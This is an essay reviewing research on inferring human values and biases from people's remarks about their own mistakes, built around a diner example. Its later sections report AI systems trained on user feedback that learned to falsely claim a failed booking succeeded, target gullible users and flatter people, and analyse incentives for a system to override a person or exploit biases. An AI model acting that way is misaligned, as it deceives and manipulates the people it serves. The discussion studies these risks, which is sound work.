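### From lies about facts to lies about values

Lies about facts might help a system learn how far to trust the remarks, because people can check facts. In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong proposes training a lie detector on facts and then using it on values. He notes that people who claim values they don't have often grimace or hesitate, even though nobody could ever prove them wrong. His explanation is that people carry a model of their own values, which makes those values feel like facts, so lying about them sets off the same reactions as lying about facts.

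The closest test found no such transfer, at least in written text. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) used true and false statements of three kinds: opinions on subjects such as abortion, memories of events, and plans for the future. They trained two sizes of FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, to tell the true statements from the false ones. Half of the opinions were false, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

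| Trained on | Accuracy on opinions, smaller model | Accuracy on opinions, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 81% | 83% |
| Memories and plans | 53% | 49% |
| All three | 79% | 83% |

The models could detect false opinions, but only after they were given examples of them. Differences in wording may explain why. True accounts of memories and plans used more concrete words than false accounts, but true opinions used fewer than false opinions, perhaps because people who hold a view on abortion reason about it in the abstract. A detector that had learned to associate concrete detail with honesty would therefore misclassify opinions.

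These models were small by current standards, and a larger one might find cues that carry over from one subject to another. Plans also differ somewhat from facts, and the models were not given the faces that Armstrong had in mind. But detectors can lose accuracy even when the subject stays the same. Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, correctly classified more than 80 per cent of people as truthful or lying from what they wrote about their weekend plans, but only 63 per cent in a new sample.

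Training on opinions directly would bring back the regress. Loconte and colleagues knew which opinions were false because the writers had followed instructions to give either a genuine or a fabricated view. That is reasonable for a study of lying, but using the same method to learn values assumes that people asked for their real opinion know it and give it.

Even a perfect detector would remove only insincere remarks. The second diner in the first table, for example, errs half the time, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. If half of her false remarks are lies and the rest are honest misjudgements, removing the lies lowers b to 0.05 and raises the share of her remaining remarks that are true from 75 to 86 per cent.

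### Three ways to raise a price

Armstrong prefers to teach a system about emotions and personal stories before it reads anyone's answers. He developed this idea from three versions of the anchoring experiment, none of which he ran. He classes the effect of a random number as a bias, the effect of a compliment as a borderline case, and the effect of a compliment broadcast to the world as rational.

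The verdicts would differ even if the offer went up by the same amount each time. The usual experiment takes place in a calm, formal room, and the experimenters have removed anything that might stir a strong feeling. People therefore see no feeling that the higher offer could express, and they attribute it to error. After a compliment, they can see the higher offer as expressing a feeling, and more so if the compliment was public.

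A later post, *Three anchorings*, compares three cases of people buying chocolate. In the first, the buyers think of the last two digits of their social security number. In the second, the seller is polite or rude. In the third, the chocolates they taste are delicious or disgusting. Armstrong expects nearly everyone to see the effect of the digits as a bias and the effect of the taste as a preference, but to disagree about the effect of the seller's rudeness.

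Suppose a buyer says "I paid too much" after each version of the first experiment. After the irrelevant number, most people would accept that the buyer had made an error. After the broadcast, they might think the buyer had paid for a good reputation and was now grumbling about the price. How far they trust the remark depends on their theory of what people care about.

The early training on emotions and stories is meant to give the system a rough version of that theory. It need not recognize them perfectly, since people don't either. Nobody would have to label which answers were true, because the system would use the categories to judge that for itself. It could also use them in its questions, such as by asking the diner whether she had felt comforted or ashamed.

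One reader supports this with an argument about money pumps, which are series of trades that lead someone with inconsistent preferences to keep paying and end up where they started. A person who enjoyed the trades would be buying entertainment, even though economists treat money pumps as proof of irrationality. The reader argues that we can't call the result a loss without knowing what sorts of things people care about, and that we can't learn this from behaviour alone.

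The proposal is weakest where the learner most needs help. A system that could recognise both seeking comfort after a hard day and giving in to temptation would still have to decide which of the two led the person to eat the burger.

### Where could the regress stop?

Armstrong accepts that his own proposal still depends on human labels. He replies that everything else people train these systems on does too, and that some ways of using the labels work better than others. An image classifier, for example, depends on people to label which photographs show cats, and it is used without proof that their judgement is correct.

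This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the regress is fatal in itself, but it doesn't show that remarks about mistakes are a good place to stop. If someone labels a dog as a cat, other people can look at the photograph and, if necessary, find the animal. They have no comparable way to check a label on the diner's burger. A more capable system wouldn't make up for bad labels. Armstrong points out that even AIXI, a theoretical learner with unlimited computing power, would fail to classify images if the labels were wrong or too few of them covered the ambiguous cases. So the designer still has to show that remarks about mistakes are mostly right, or at least wrong in known ways.

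Another reply is that the learner doesn't have to trust any single source very far, because many weak assumptions that agree can support a strong conclusion. The three-sign calculation is a precise example, because it doesn't assume that any of the signs is accurate. Sammy Martin's method of comparing what people do with what they approve of relies on the same idea. He expects it to help even in Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, unless people's wants differ between the two sources more than their biases do.

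Agreement among the assumptions is stronger evidence when each could be wrong independently of the others. Suppose the error account starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and ten assumptions each favour it by odds of 3 to 2. If the assumptions are independent, together they raise its probability to 98 per cent. If all ten are versions of one intuition about tired people and burgers, they raise it only to 60 per cent.

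Armstrong is hopeful because people widely agree about what is irrational. He says that almost everyone thinks people are less rational when drunk, and that even the exceptions are widely known, such as drink relieving an irrational fear of company. He explains this agreement by suggesting that people have similar models of themselves and use them to interpret one another. But if so, their judgements have a common origin, and a thousand people who agree about the diner may provide little more evidence than the first one did.

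Armstrong thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, because the shared model is part of what defines human values, so agreement needn't reflect anything beyond it. If so, the model would be a reasonable guide to what people usually mean by a mistake, but less reliable for someone who differs from the usual pattern. A reader of the 2018 post about bacon imagined an extreme case, a man called John who has no values and chooses at random between sleeping, picking flowers and killing cats. Armstrong replied that a system relying on common human assumptions would necessarily project human characteristics onto John, and would probably take him for a crazy but basically normal human.

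## What have learning systems done with reports of error so far?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the proposal that a system could infer what people want, or how they tend to err, from their remarks about their own past choices. The closest experiments test parts of it. In some, people judge a choice again after learning more, or correct what a system inferred from it. In others, a system learns a planner, copies flawed demonstrations, or labels choices as errors on its own.

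### Asking again once the outcome is known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping chatbots from the same small language model. A larger model played the customers and rated the chatbots' advice. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customers found out whether the product met their needs.

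The researchers then tested the two chatbots on 200 people, each used by half of them. Every participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. Liang and colleagues count a return as regret.

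| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1 to 5) | Second rating | Value of the decision | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The value is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, although one gave much worse advice. Training on early ratings had rewarded false claims, such as telling a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

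This is encouraging for remarks people make after discovering a fact. But the researchers set the requirement, so buyers only had to compare the product with it, whereas the diner already knew what a burger was when she ordered one. The chatbots also learned to give better advice, which doesn't require a model of the buyers' biases. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so someone who passed over a suitable television had no reason to complain.

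### Correcting what a system infers

People can also comment on what a system infers from their choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 450 people judge moral dilemmas and 449 others choose between films. In two of the three versions of each experiment, the system followed each of 20 choices by telling people what it would conclude, for instance that they loved emotionally rich films. In one of these versions, people confirmed or removed each conclusion. In the other, they could move it along a five-level scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The researchers then checked whether the corrections helped predict each person's other choices.

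| Form of correction | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (could be chance) |
| Move along the scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. In all four cases, people preferred the profile that included their corrections to the one based on choices alone, even where the corrections had not improved the predictions.

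In that exception, people may have liked a flattering but inaccurate description of their taste, or the description may have been right about what they wanted and their choices wrong. A test that scores corrections by how well they predict choices can't distinguish these explanations, because it treats the choices as correct. If the diner removed "loves burgers" from her profile, the system would predict her choices on tired evenings less well, whether or not she was right to remove it.

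People's general explanations may be less useful than corrections to particular inferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users named urgency as their main reason for wanting a system's help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they wanted help with. The paper suggests that they named urgency because urgent emails are easier to remember and because wanting to save time sounds more professional than wanting to avoid mental effort. The diner could favor tiredness as an explanation for similar reasons.

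### Learning a planner

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested the idea of learning people's biases from data in 2019. They used simulated agents moving through mazes, each a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents were short-sighted or gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the agents also made random errors.

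The researchers used a neural network to learn the planner and tried two ways to get around the impossibility result. In one, they trained the network on 7,000 mazes with the rewards marked, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, they gave it no real rewards, but started it as a copy of a perfect planner and then adjusted it using the agents' behaviour. The score is the reward a system would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

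| Starting point | Average score |
|---|---|
| Known rewards in 7,000 mazes | 89.5% |
| A near-rational planner, then adjusted | 86.4% |
| Fixed assumption that agents are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Fixed assumption that agents are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| No known rewards and no rational start | 2.6% |

The network in the last row predicted behaviour well but learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted, as the impossibility result would suggest. When the researchers moved the walls and left the rewards in place, it predicted 72 per cent of an unbiased agent's moves, compared with 62 and 64 per cent for the networks in the first two rows.

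Learning the biases had a drawback too, because the neural networks planned imprecisely. A conventional planning program with no model of bias scored higher than both learned planners on all six agents that made no random errors. It did very badly on some of the others, scoring 9 per cent on an agent whose only fault was random error. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need an approach between learning everything from data and relying on known biases.

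Error labels might replace the known rewards, but they contain much less information. A learner given all the rewards in a maze can calculate how far short each move falls, and so can identify the sound choices as well as the errors. An error label shows only that one choice fell short. In the experiment, mazes with known rewards outnumbered the rest by seven to one, whereas Armstrong's optimistic scenario involves only a handful of labels.

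Labels might work better as a supplement to the near-rational start, in which the learner assumes that the diner generally chooses well. The learner would then use her remarks to find the situations in which she doesn't. Even then, a remark about dinner would help with other decisions only if she errs in the same way in both. Shah and colleagues assumed that people had the same biases across their mazes, but they call this a strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

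*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) replaces the assumption that people are nearly rational with the assumption that they improve. Over T choices, a person's total shortfall relative to the best fixed choice in hindsight must grow more slowly than T, so the average shortfall tends to zero. If the total were at most √T, for example, the average would be at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. This assumption suits a beginner at a game, but it suits the diner badly if she has been making the same error for years, because a system that relies on it must eventually infer that she wants what she keeps ordering.

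### Robots with clumsy teachers

The problem is simpler for robots that learn by copying people, since a person who tries to show a robot how to hit a puck and misses has plainly made an error. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) describes methods that deal with such errors by asking a person to mark some demonstrations as expert or grade a few on a scale. The system then uses these ratings to estimate the quality of the rest. Sagheb and Losey object that the ratings are slow to collect and subjective.

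Other labels mark a moment within a demonstration. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), annotators mark the point at which a demonstrator starts to correct a slip, such as a missed grasp. They leave out demonstrations in which the person picked up the wrong object and carried on, failed to fix the mistake, or dropped something out of reach. These rules keep the labels clear, but they select errors that someone noticed and fixed at once. Picking up the wrong object and carrying on is closer to acting on a bias, because the person does the wrong thing without faltering.

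Sagheb and Losey's own method, Counter-BC, uses no ratings. It treats each demonstrated action as

a = a* + ε,

where a* is what the person meant to do and ε is the error. The learner may replace any action with another one within a distance Δ of it, and it looks for replacements that make the whole set of demonstrations fit a simple, consistent policy. If Δ is zero, it just copies what people did.

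Twenty people taught the system to steer a car through a junction, balance a pole on a cart, drive round a track and play air hockey with a real robot arm. For air hockey, each person steered the arm with a joystick for two minutes, sometimes missing the puck or hitting it off-centre. Robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than robots trained with three other methods, and took less time per hit. They also moved the arm less per hit than robots trained with two of those methods. Robots trained with the third method moved the arm about as little per hit, but only because they stayed near their starting position and often missed.

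The method depends on errors pointing in different directions. In the tests with simulated teachers, the researchers added random errors that were as likely to go one way as the other. If every teacher hit the puck too far to the left, the simplest policy close to their demonstrations would do the same. Choosing Δ also requires care, because too large a value removes details that people intended and can make the robot perform worse than one that copies the demonstrations.

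Counter-BC can also mistake variety for error. If people sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the learned policy will probably use only one side. Sagheb and Losey expect a similar result when teachers have different goals. A learner that applied the same principle to the diner would tend to treat either her burgers or her salads as noise.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot looks for features of a task that vary widely between demonstrations, describes its uncertainty in ordinary language, and asks the person for new demonstrations that address it. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's rewards better than random requests or collecting more data. Wide variation could mean that the person found a feature hard to control or that they didn't care about it. By asking, the robot doesn't have to decide which from the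 original demonstrations alone.

### The cost of a wrong model of bias

A learner that relies on remarks will never have a perfect model of the speaker, so it matters how much damage small errors in that model do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, proves that they can do great damage in the worst case, but the proof relies on a contrived person who behaves almost exactly as the learner expects, except at the actions that happen to be in the data.

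The more reassuring theorem, in which the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model, excludes such people. Roughly, it requires that if raising the value of something makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again. Ordinary self-control can violate this. As someone comes to like biscuits more, they might become less likely to leave the shop without any, until they like them so much that they stop buying them to keep them out of the house.

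Hong and colleagues also tested real behaviour. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and they tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The learner had to infer the position of the pad from how they flew. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the players from near-perfect pilots to ones more like the real players.

That result supports efforts to learn about people's biases, including from what they say. But the reward was a single number, and everyone was trying to land on the pad. The theorem likewise assumes that the data would identify the true reward if the model were right. It doesn't address the diner's case, where two models fit equally well but imply different rewards.

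Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learner that knew a person's type of irrationality inferred rewards better from that person's behavior than from a perfect expert's. For instance, an agent that always walks to the biggest prize reveals little about the smaller ones, while an agent with a known weakness for nearby prizes shows which of them tempt it. If the diner's explanation is right, a learner could therefore infer something from her errors that it could not infer from faultless orders.

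When the form of the bias is unknown, a learner can at least estimate how reliable each kind of evidence is. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues fit a separate β, the measure of reliability in the noisy-rationality formula, to demonstrations, comparisons and decisions to stop a robot. They found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose salad is worth one unit more to the diner than the burger, and she orders the burger. Under her true values, that order has a probability of 27 per cent if β is 1 but only 0.7 per cent if β is 5, so at the higher β a single slip makes the learner nearly rule out those values. If she never slips, setting β too low only leaves the learner less certain than it could be.

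Seven people steered an agent through a grid, using controls that were deliberately hard to use, and also compared pairs of routes. They made many errors in the demonstrations, and fitting β improved what the learner inferred from them. They found the comparisons easy, and fitting β did not worsen what the learner inferred from those. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which kind of evidence to ask for.

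A designer could treat remarks about mistakes as another kind of evidence with its own β. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β by giving people goals and watching how well they pursued them, so fitting it for remarks would require people to comment on choices they had made in pursuit of an assigned goal. Liang and colleagues' shopping task could provide such comments. Because the researchers know which purchases were errors, they could count how often buyers call bad purchases mistakes and how often they say the same of good ones, which are the two rates the reporter model needs. Those rates would apply to errors of fact and might not carry over to remarks about dinners.

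### Letting a model find the errors

Several recent methods look for errors in human judgements without asking the people who made them. One removes unreliable raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that excluding raters with highly inconsistent answers reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters' answers leaned in a particular direction, so the choice to keep or exclude them affects what a system learns to value.

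In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers flipped individual preferences that conflicted with a trained model's output, which made up 25 per cent of one public dataset and 20 per cent of another. Language models trained on the altered data improved more than models trained on the original. This suggests that the flips corrected more errors than they introduced, though a rater with sincere but unusual tastes would look much like a careless one.

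Horter and colleagues reduce the weight of suspect judgements. A language model estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a known cognitive bias, and the learner sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The weight falls towards zero as D rises above the threshold θ, and k determines how sharply. The estimate depends on the answer the rater chose as well as the question, so a rater who avoids a common mistake keeps full weight.

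A test of adjusting β used questions with accepted answers and simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times out of four. At that ratio, a sound answer needs more than three times the weight of a biased one to win. Before training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4 per cent of the time. After training, it did so about 2 per cent of the time with a fixed β and 67.6 per cent of the time with the adjusted β.

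The gain depended on whether the judging model could recognize the bias. For 21 types of bias, it picked out the biased answer more than 85 per cent of the time, and training on the adjusted weights improved each by over 80 percentage points. For four other types, it was close to guessing, and the improvement was at most one point. This judge was a small model. A much stronger one, which Horter and colleagues used on a smaller set of questions, was right 98 per cent of the time.

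For some biases, the small judge consistently mistook the sound answer for the biased one. Horter and colleagues corrected this by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to determine when to reverse its verdicts. This resembles Armstrong's hope that a few labels could make usable what a system has already learned from human writing. The labels must be correct, though, since wrong ones could have reversed verdicts that were right. Here they came from questions whose answers psychologists and statisticians agree on, such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller.

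Labels for choices like the diner's would have to come from people's own judgements instead. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) includes interview questions that could produce such labels. The questions are about moments when a rater's answer and explanation seemed at odds, and whether the rater would now approach the case differently. A designer could compare the replies with a judging model's verdicts, if the raters had not seen the verdicts first.

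## What happens when a system acts on these remarks?

The inferences described so far assume that the learner reads the diner's remarks without influencing them. This is no longer true once the learner also plans her meals, talks to her, or earns a reward when she is content with her choices.

In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong proposes trusting regret but warns that designers must balance this assumption with others, "lest we simply create a regret-minimiser". Suppose a designer rewards a system for reducing how often people say they made a mistake. The diner would choose wrongly at 40 of her next 100 dinners. She remarks on 30 per cent of her errors and never calls a sound choice a mistake.

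| What the system does | Errors she makes | Chance that she remarks on an error | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Reminds her of her plans on tired evenings | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Reassures her at breakfast | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Orders every dinner for her | 0, since she chooses nothing | – | 0 |

If the system is scored on reducing these remarks, reassuring the diner scores better than helping her choose, and ordering for her scores better than either, whatever the system orders. The incentive is worst with someone who regrets every choice, a case imagined by a reader of Armstrong's post. Better dinners would not reduce that person's remarks, so the system could score well only by changing what the person says or by taking the choices away.

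A system can learn such shortcuts in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether they should travel at all. In another task, only 2 per cent of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible, and behaved properly with everyone else. A check on average behaviour could therefore miss the few diners whom a system had learned to talk out of their regrets. The researchers designed the gullible users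 to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would reward such behaviour.

Rewarding the system for serving R instead of for reducing remarks doesn't alone solve the problem. If the system is still learning R from the remarks while it acts, it may gain by influencing them so that it infers an R that is easy to satisfy. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, cite earlier work showing that systems which learn their objective while pursuing it have an incentive to manipulate the learning.

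### Overriding a person

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper uses planner–reward pairs to describe this kind of influence. They say that a system overrides a person when it changes how the person behaves and what they appear to want, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. The person's full policy already includes what they would do in those situations. Armstrong and Mindermann add a marker to each situation that records whether the system has intervened. The person follows their usual policy unless it has, in which case they perfectly pursue some other reward function that the system picks.

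Suppose an app works on the diner until she orders milkshakes for dinner and says she is glad she did. Before this she wanted salad and always ordered it. Three of the accounts that Armstrong and Mindermann consider would fit:

| What she wants after the intervention | Her planner after the intervention |
|---|---|
| Milkshakes | Rational |
| Milkshakes | Indifferent: she would order milkshakes whatever she wanted |
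| Salad | Indifferent |

The third account is the only one in which the app has forced her to act against what she wants. Her behaviour fits all three equally well. But she says the milkshakes were a good choice, so a learner that assumes her remarks are true will reject the third account even if it is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that an action overrides R if it puts the person in a situation where their policy has a large shortfall by R. They point out an odd consequence of this definition: failing to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding them, because the shortfall is measured against the best the system could have brought about. If the tired diner's burger is an error, a system that lets her eat it would be overriding her. They add that their model doesn't yet include any idea of "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

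### Why taking over pays

Without such an idea, a system that judges someone irrational always has something to gain by taking control. Suppose salad is worth 1 to the diner and a burger 0, and she orders the burger only when she is tired, which is four evenings out of ten. She gets 6 over those ten evenings, but would get 10 if a system made her order salad every time. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational person if it is to serve them well. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument, since such a robot would take control from the person.

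Even a perfectly rational person is not safe from a system that is slightly unsure what she wants. Suppose the best the diner can get from the restaurants near her is worth 6. The system sees a 2 per cent chance that, if it made her crave tap water, water would then be what she truly wanted. Water is always available, so that craving would be worth 10, and pursuing it would cost her real wants only 0.05. The expected value of intervening is

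0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 5.95 = 6.03,

which is slightly more than 6.

After one remark about tiredness, the learner in the earlier calculation gave the error account a probability of 86 per cent. Suppose the diner orders a burger on the next tired evening, and the system can change the order to salad. Changing it gains 1 if the burger is an error and loses 1 if she wants it, so the expected gain is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. The system would still overrule her at 57 per cent, the probability after three remarks when the learner allowed for habitual excuses.

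A designer could add a cost, c, for overruling her. If p is the probability of the error account, the system should then overrule her only if

p > (1 + c) / 2.

At c = 0.5 the system needs to be 75 per cent sure before it overrules her, and at c = 1 it never does. But it can't learn c from her remarks about burgers, because she could think every burger was a mistake and still hate having somebody change her order.

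Overruling her also removes evidence that could correct the system. If she ate the burger and said nothing about it the next morning, that would be evidence against the view that choosing it was a mistake, but a system that always replaces the burger never gets this evidence. She may protest that evening, but a system that already attributes her choices to tiredness is likely to attribute her protest to it too.

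### Exploiting a bias

Gorman and Armstrong argue that a system that knows people's biases is more dangerous than one that knows what they want, because it can exploit a bias without giving them anything in return. They conclude that systems should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. If they are right, a system should not start by learning biases from people's remarks about their mistakes.

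They illustrate the argument with a simulated service that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. Five numbers describe what a user likes, and five describe the user's weakness for tricks such as cliffhangers. Every video has ten matching numbers. If Δ_R is the distance between user and video on the first five and Δ_p the distance on the other five, the chance that the user watches to the end is

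exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

Watching a video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, and doing something else is worth 0. If a video's Δ_R² and Δ_p² are both 0.13, the user has a 77 per cent chance of watching it to the end, and watching it leaves them 3 points worse off than doing something else.

A system that had all ten numbers and was designed only to get its videos watched succeeded about 77 per cent of the time, with an average value to users of about −2.4. A system that always picked the video users would like best got it watched only 46 per cent of the time, but the average value to users was about +3. Among the systems designed only to get views, the one that started with information only about users' weaknesses did the most harm at first, and the one that started with information only about their likes did the least.

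The simulation supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Likes and weaknesses enter the viewing formula in the same way, so knowing either was equally useful for getting videos watched. The systems also learned from what users watched, and all those whose only goal was views moved towards the same behaviour, including one that began with no knowledge of the user. Withholding the labels would therefore have delayed the exploitation without preventing it. Similarly, a burger chain can learn from the diner's orders when an advertisement will work, so her remark that the burgers were mistakes would only let it start exploiting her sooner.

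The simulation also assumes that somebody has sorted the ten numbers into likes and weaknesses. A system meant to help people needs those labels more than the exploiter does, because if it couldn't tell the two apart and treated watching as proof of liking, it would pick the same videos as the exploiter. Gorman and Armstrong's worry is stronger for systems still in development, since designers are likely to add normative assumptions by trial and error, and a system may have learned people's biases well before it has the right aims. That is a reason to be careful about who gets the remarks and when.

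### Moving people's judgements

A system can change what people say about a choice without changing what they want from it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people how points are scored in a delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of routes. A person can judge a route by the points it collects or by how far it falls short of the best possible play. Someone using the first method would rate a winning lottery ticket above a losing one, while someone using the second would call buying either ticket a poor decision. When the researchers displayed one of these figures beside each route, people's judgements moved towards it, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate one of the figures had a similar effect.

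The researchers did this to help the learner, and the rewards it inferred usually improved. Designers could likewise teach people to call a choice a mistake only if it was poor given what they knew at the time. But a system rewarded for fewer remarks about mistakes could use the same methods to teach people a more forgiving standard.

Conversation can also change people's verdicts on their own past conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial ones did, and the rest talked to one that endorsed them less often. The first group rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make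 amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher. The conflict was already over, so the chatbot had changed only the verdict, as in the breakfast row of the first table. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the difference may come partly from the less agreeable chatbot persuading people that they were in the wrong.

Advice before a decision can have a better effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, and compared those who consulted a chatbot with those who did not. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. Even so, people's choices moved away from their initial leanings by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite.

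In their tasks with a right answer, people who consulted the chatbot became more accurate and more confident. In tasks that depended on people's own preferences, confidence rose by almost as much, but nobody could check whether the choices had improved. So if the diner consults a chatbot and then makes fewer remarks about mistakes, a learner that relies on her remarks can't tell from that alone whether she is choosing better or just feels surer. Greater confidence doesn't show that her choices have improved, because in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), information tailored to people's own hypotheses made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

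Real conversations show the same gap between regret and error. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted, and they often regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, people had acted on conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most still held those beliefs. Such cases were very rare, and the method could detect regret only if people voiced it in the same conversation. But in a separate set of rated conversations, those in which people had adopted false beliefs got more approval than average. Training a system to avoid regret would therefore teach it to stop writing people's messages for them without discouraging it from misleading them.

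People may not resist this influence. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people who had a choice picked a sycophantic assistant over more balanced ones because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked their chatbot less when the researchers made it more flattering than usual, so people seem to want agreement only up to a point.

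### Protecting the remarks and the person

One remedy is to use only remarks that people made before the system could influence them. The system can't change what the diner said last year, so this removes its incentive to influence what she says. But the record will go out of date, and other assistants may have influenced it already. The remedy also doesn't stop the system from overruling her. The 86 per cent came from a single remark made before the system did anything, and it was enough to justify replacing her burger. Using only earlier remarks makes this problem worse, because it excludes anything she says about the replacement.

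Another remedy is to keep using new judgements but collect them after a simulated outcome, as Liang and colleagues did for their shopping chatbot. If the simulation leaves out what the chatbot said to the customer, the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes, though the simulation may still be wrong about the outcome. This works when the outcome is whether a television has 8K resolution. With a burger, the outcome that matters is partly how the diner judges it afterwards, and the system can influence that judgement.

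Neutral questions help less than they seem to, because it is hard to know which questions are neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried changing only the question. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes", rather than which one people preferred, moved judgements slightly towards counting points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no reliable difference. In a version of the game with an element of chance, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people towards judging by shortfall, which the researchers had not intended. The effects were small and each group had only nine or ten people, but if researchers can't predict how a question will affect answers, a designer can't assume that "How was dinner?" has no effect. A more practical safeguard is to fix the wording in advance, so that the system can't search for the question that produces the fewest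 complaints.

The last remedy is to ask the diner before changing her order, but this protects her only if the designer makes her answer binding. A system that treats her answer only as more evidence may still overrule her. Suppose that on a tired evening she would say "leave my order alone" 90 per cent of the time if the burger is an error and 95 per cent of the time if she wants it. Her refusal then lowers the probability that the burger is an error only from 86 to 85 per cent, so the system changes her order anyway.

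If a system must follow a person's answer, it has an incentive to influence that answer. In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks when that led to better ratings. The designer could limit this influence by having the system ask a fixed question and add no advice.

The designer must also decide when the system should ask. If it asks the diner on a rested morning whether to order salad on tired evenings, it lets her rested preference override her tired one, although her remark did not settle which should prevail. The system could accept her morning instruction but let her cancel it at any time. Then, if it is wrong about her tiredness, she only has to ask for her burger. If it is right, she will sometimes cancel the salad and regret it the next day.
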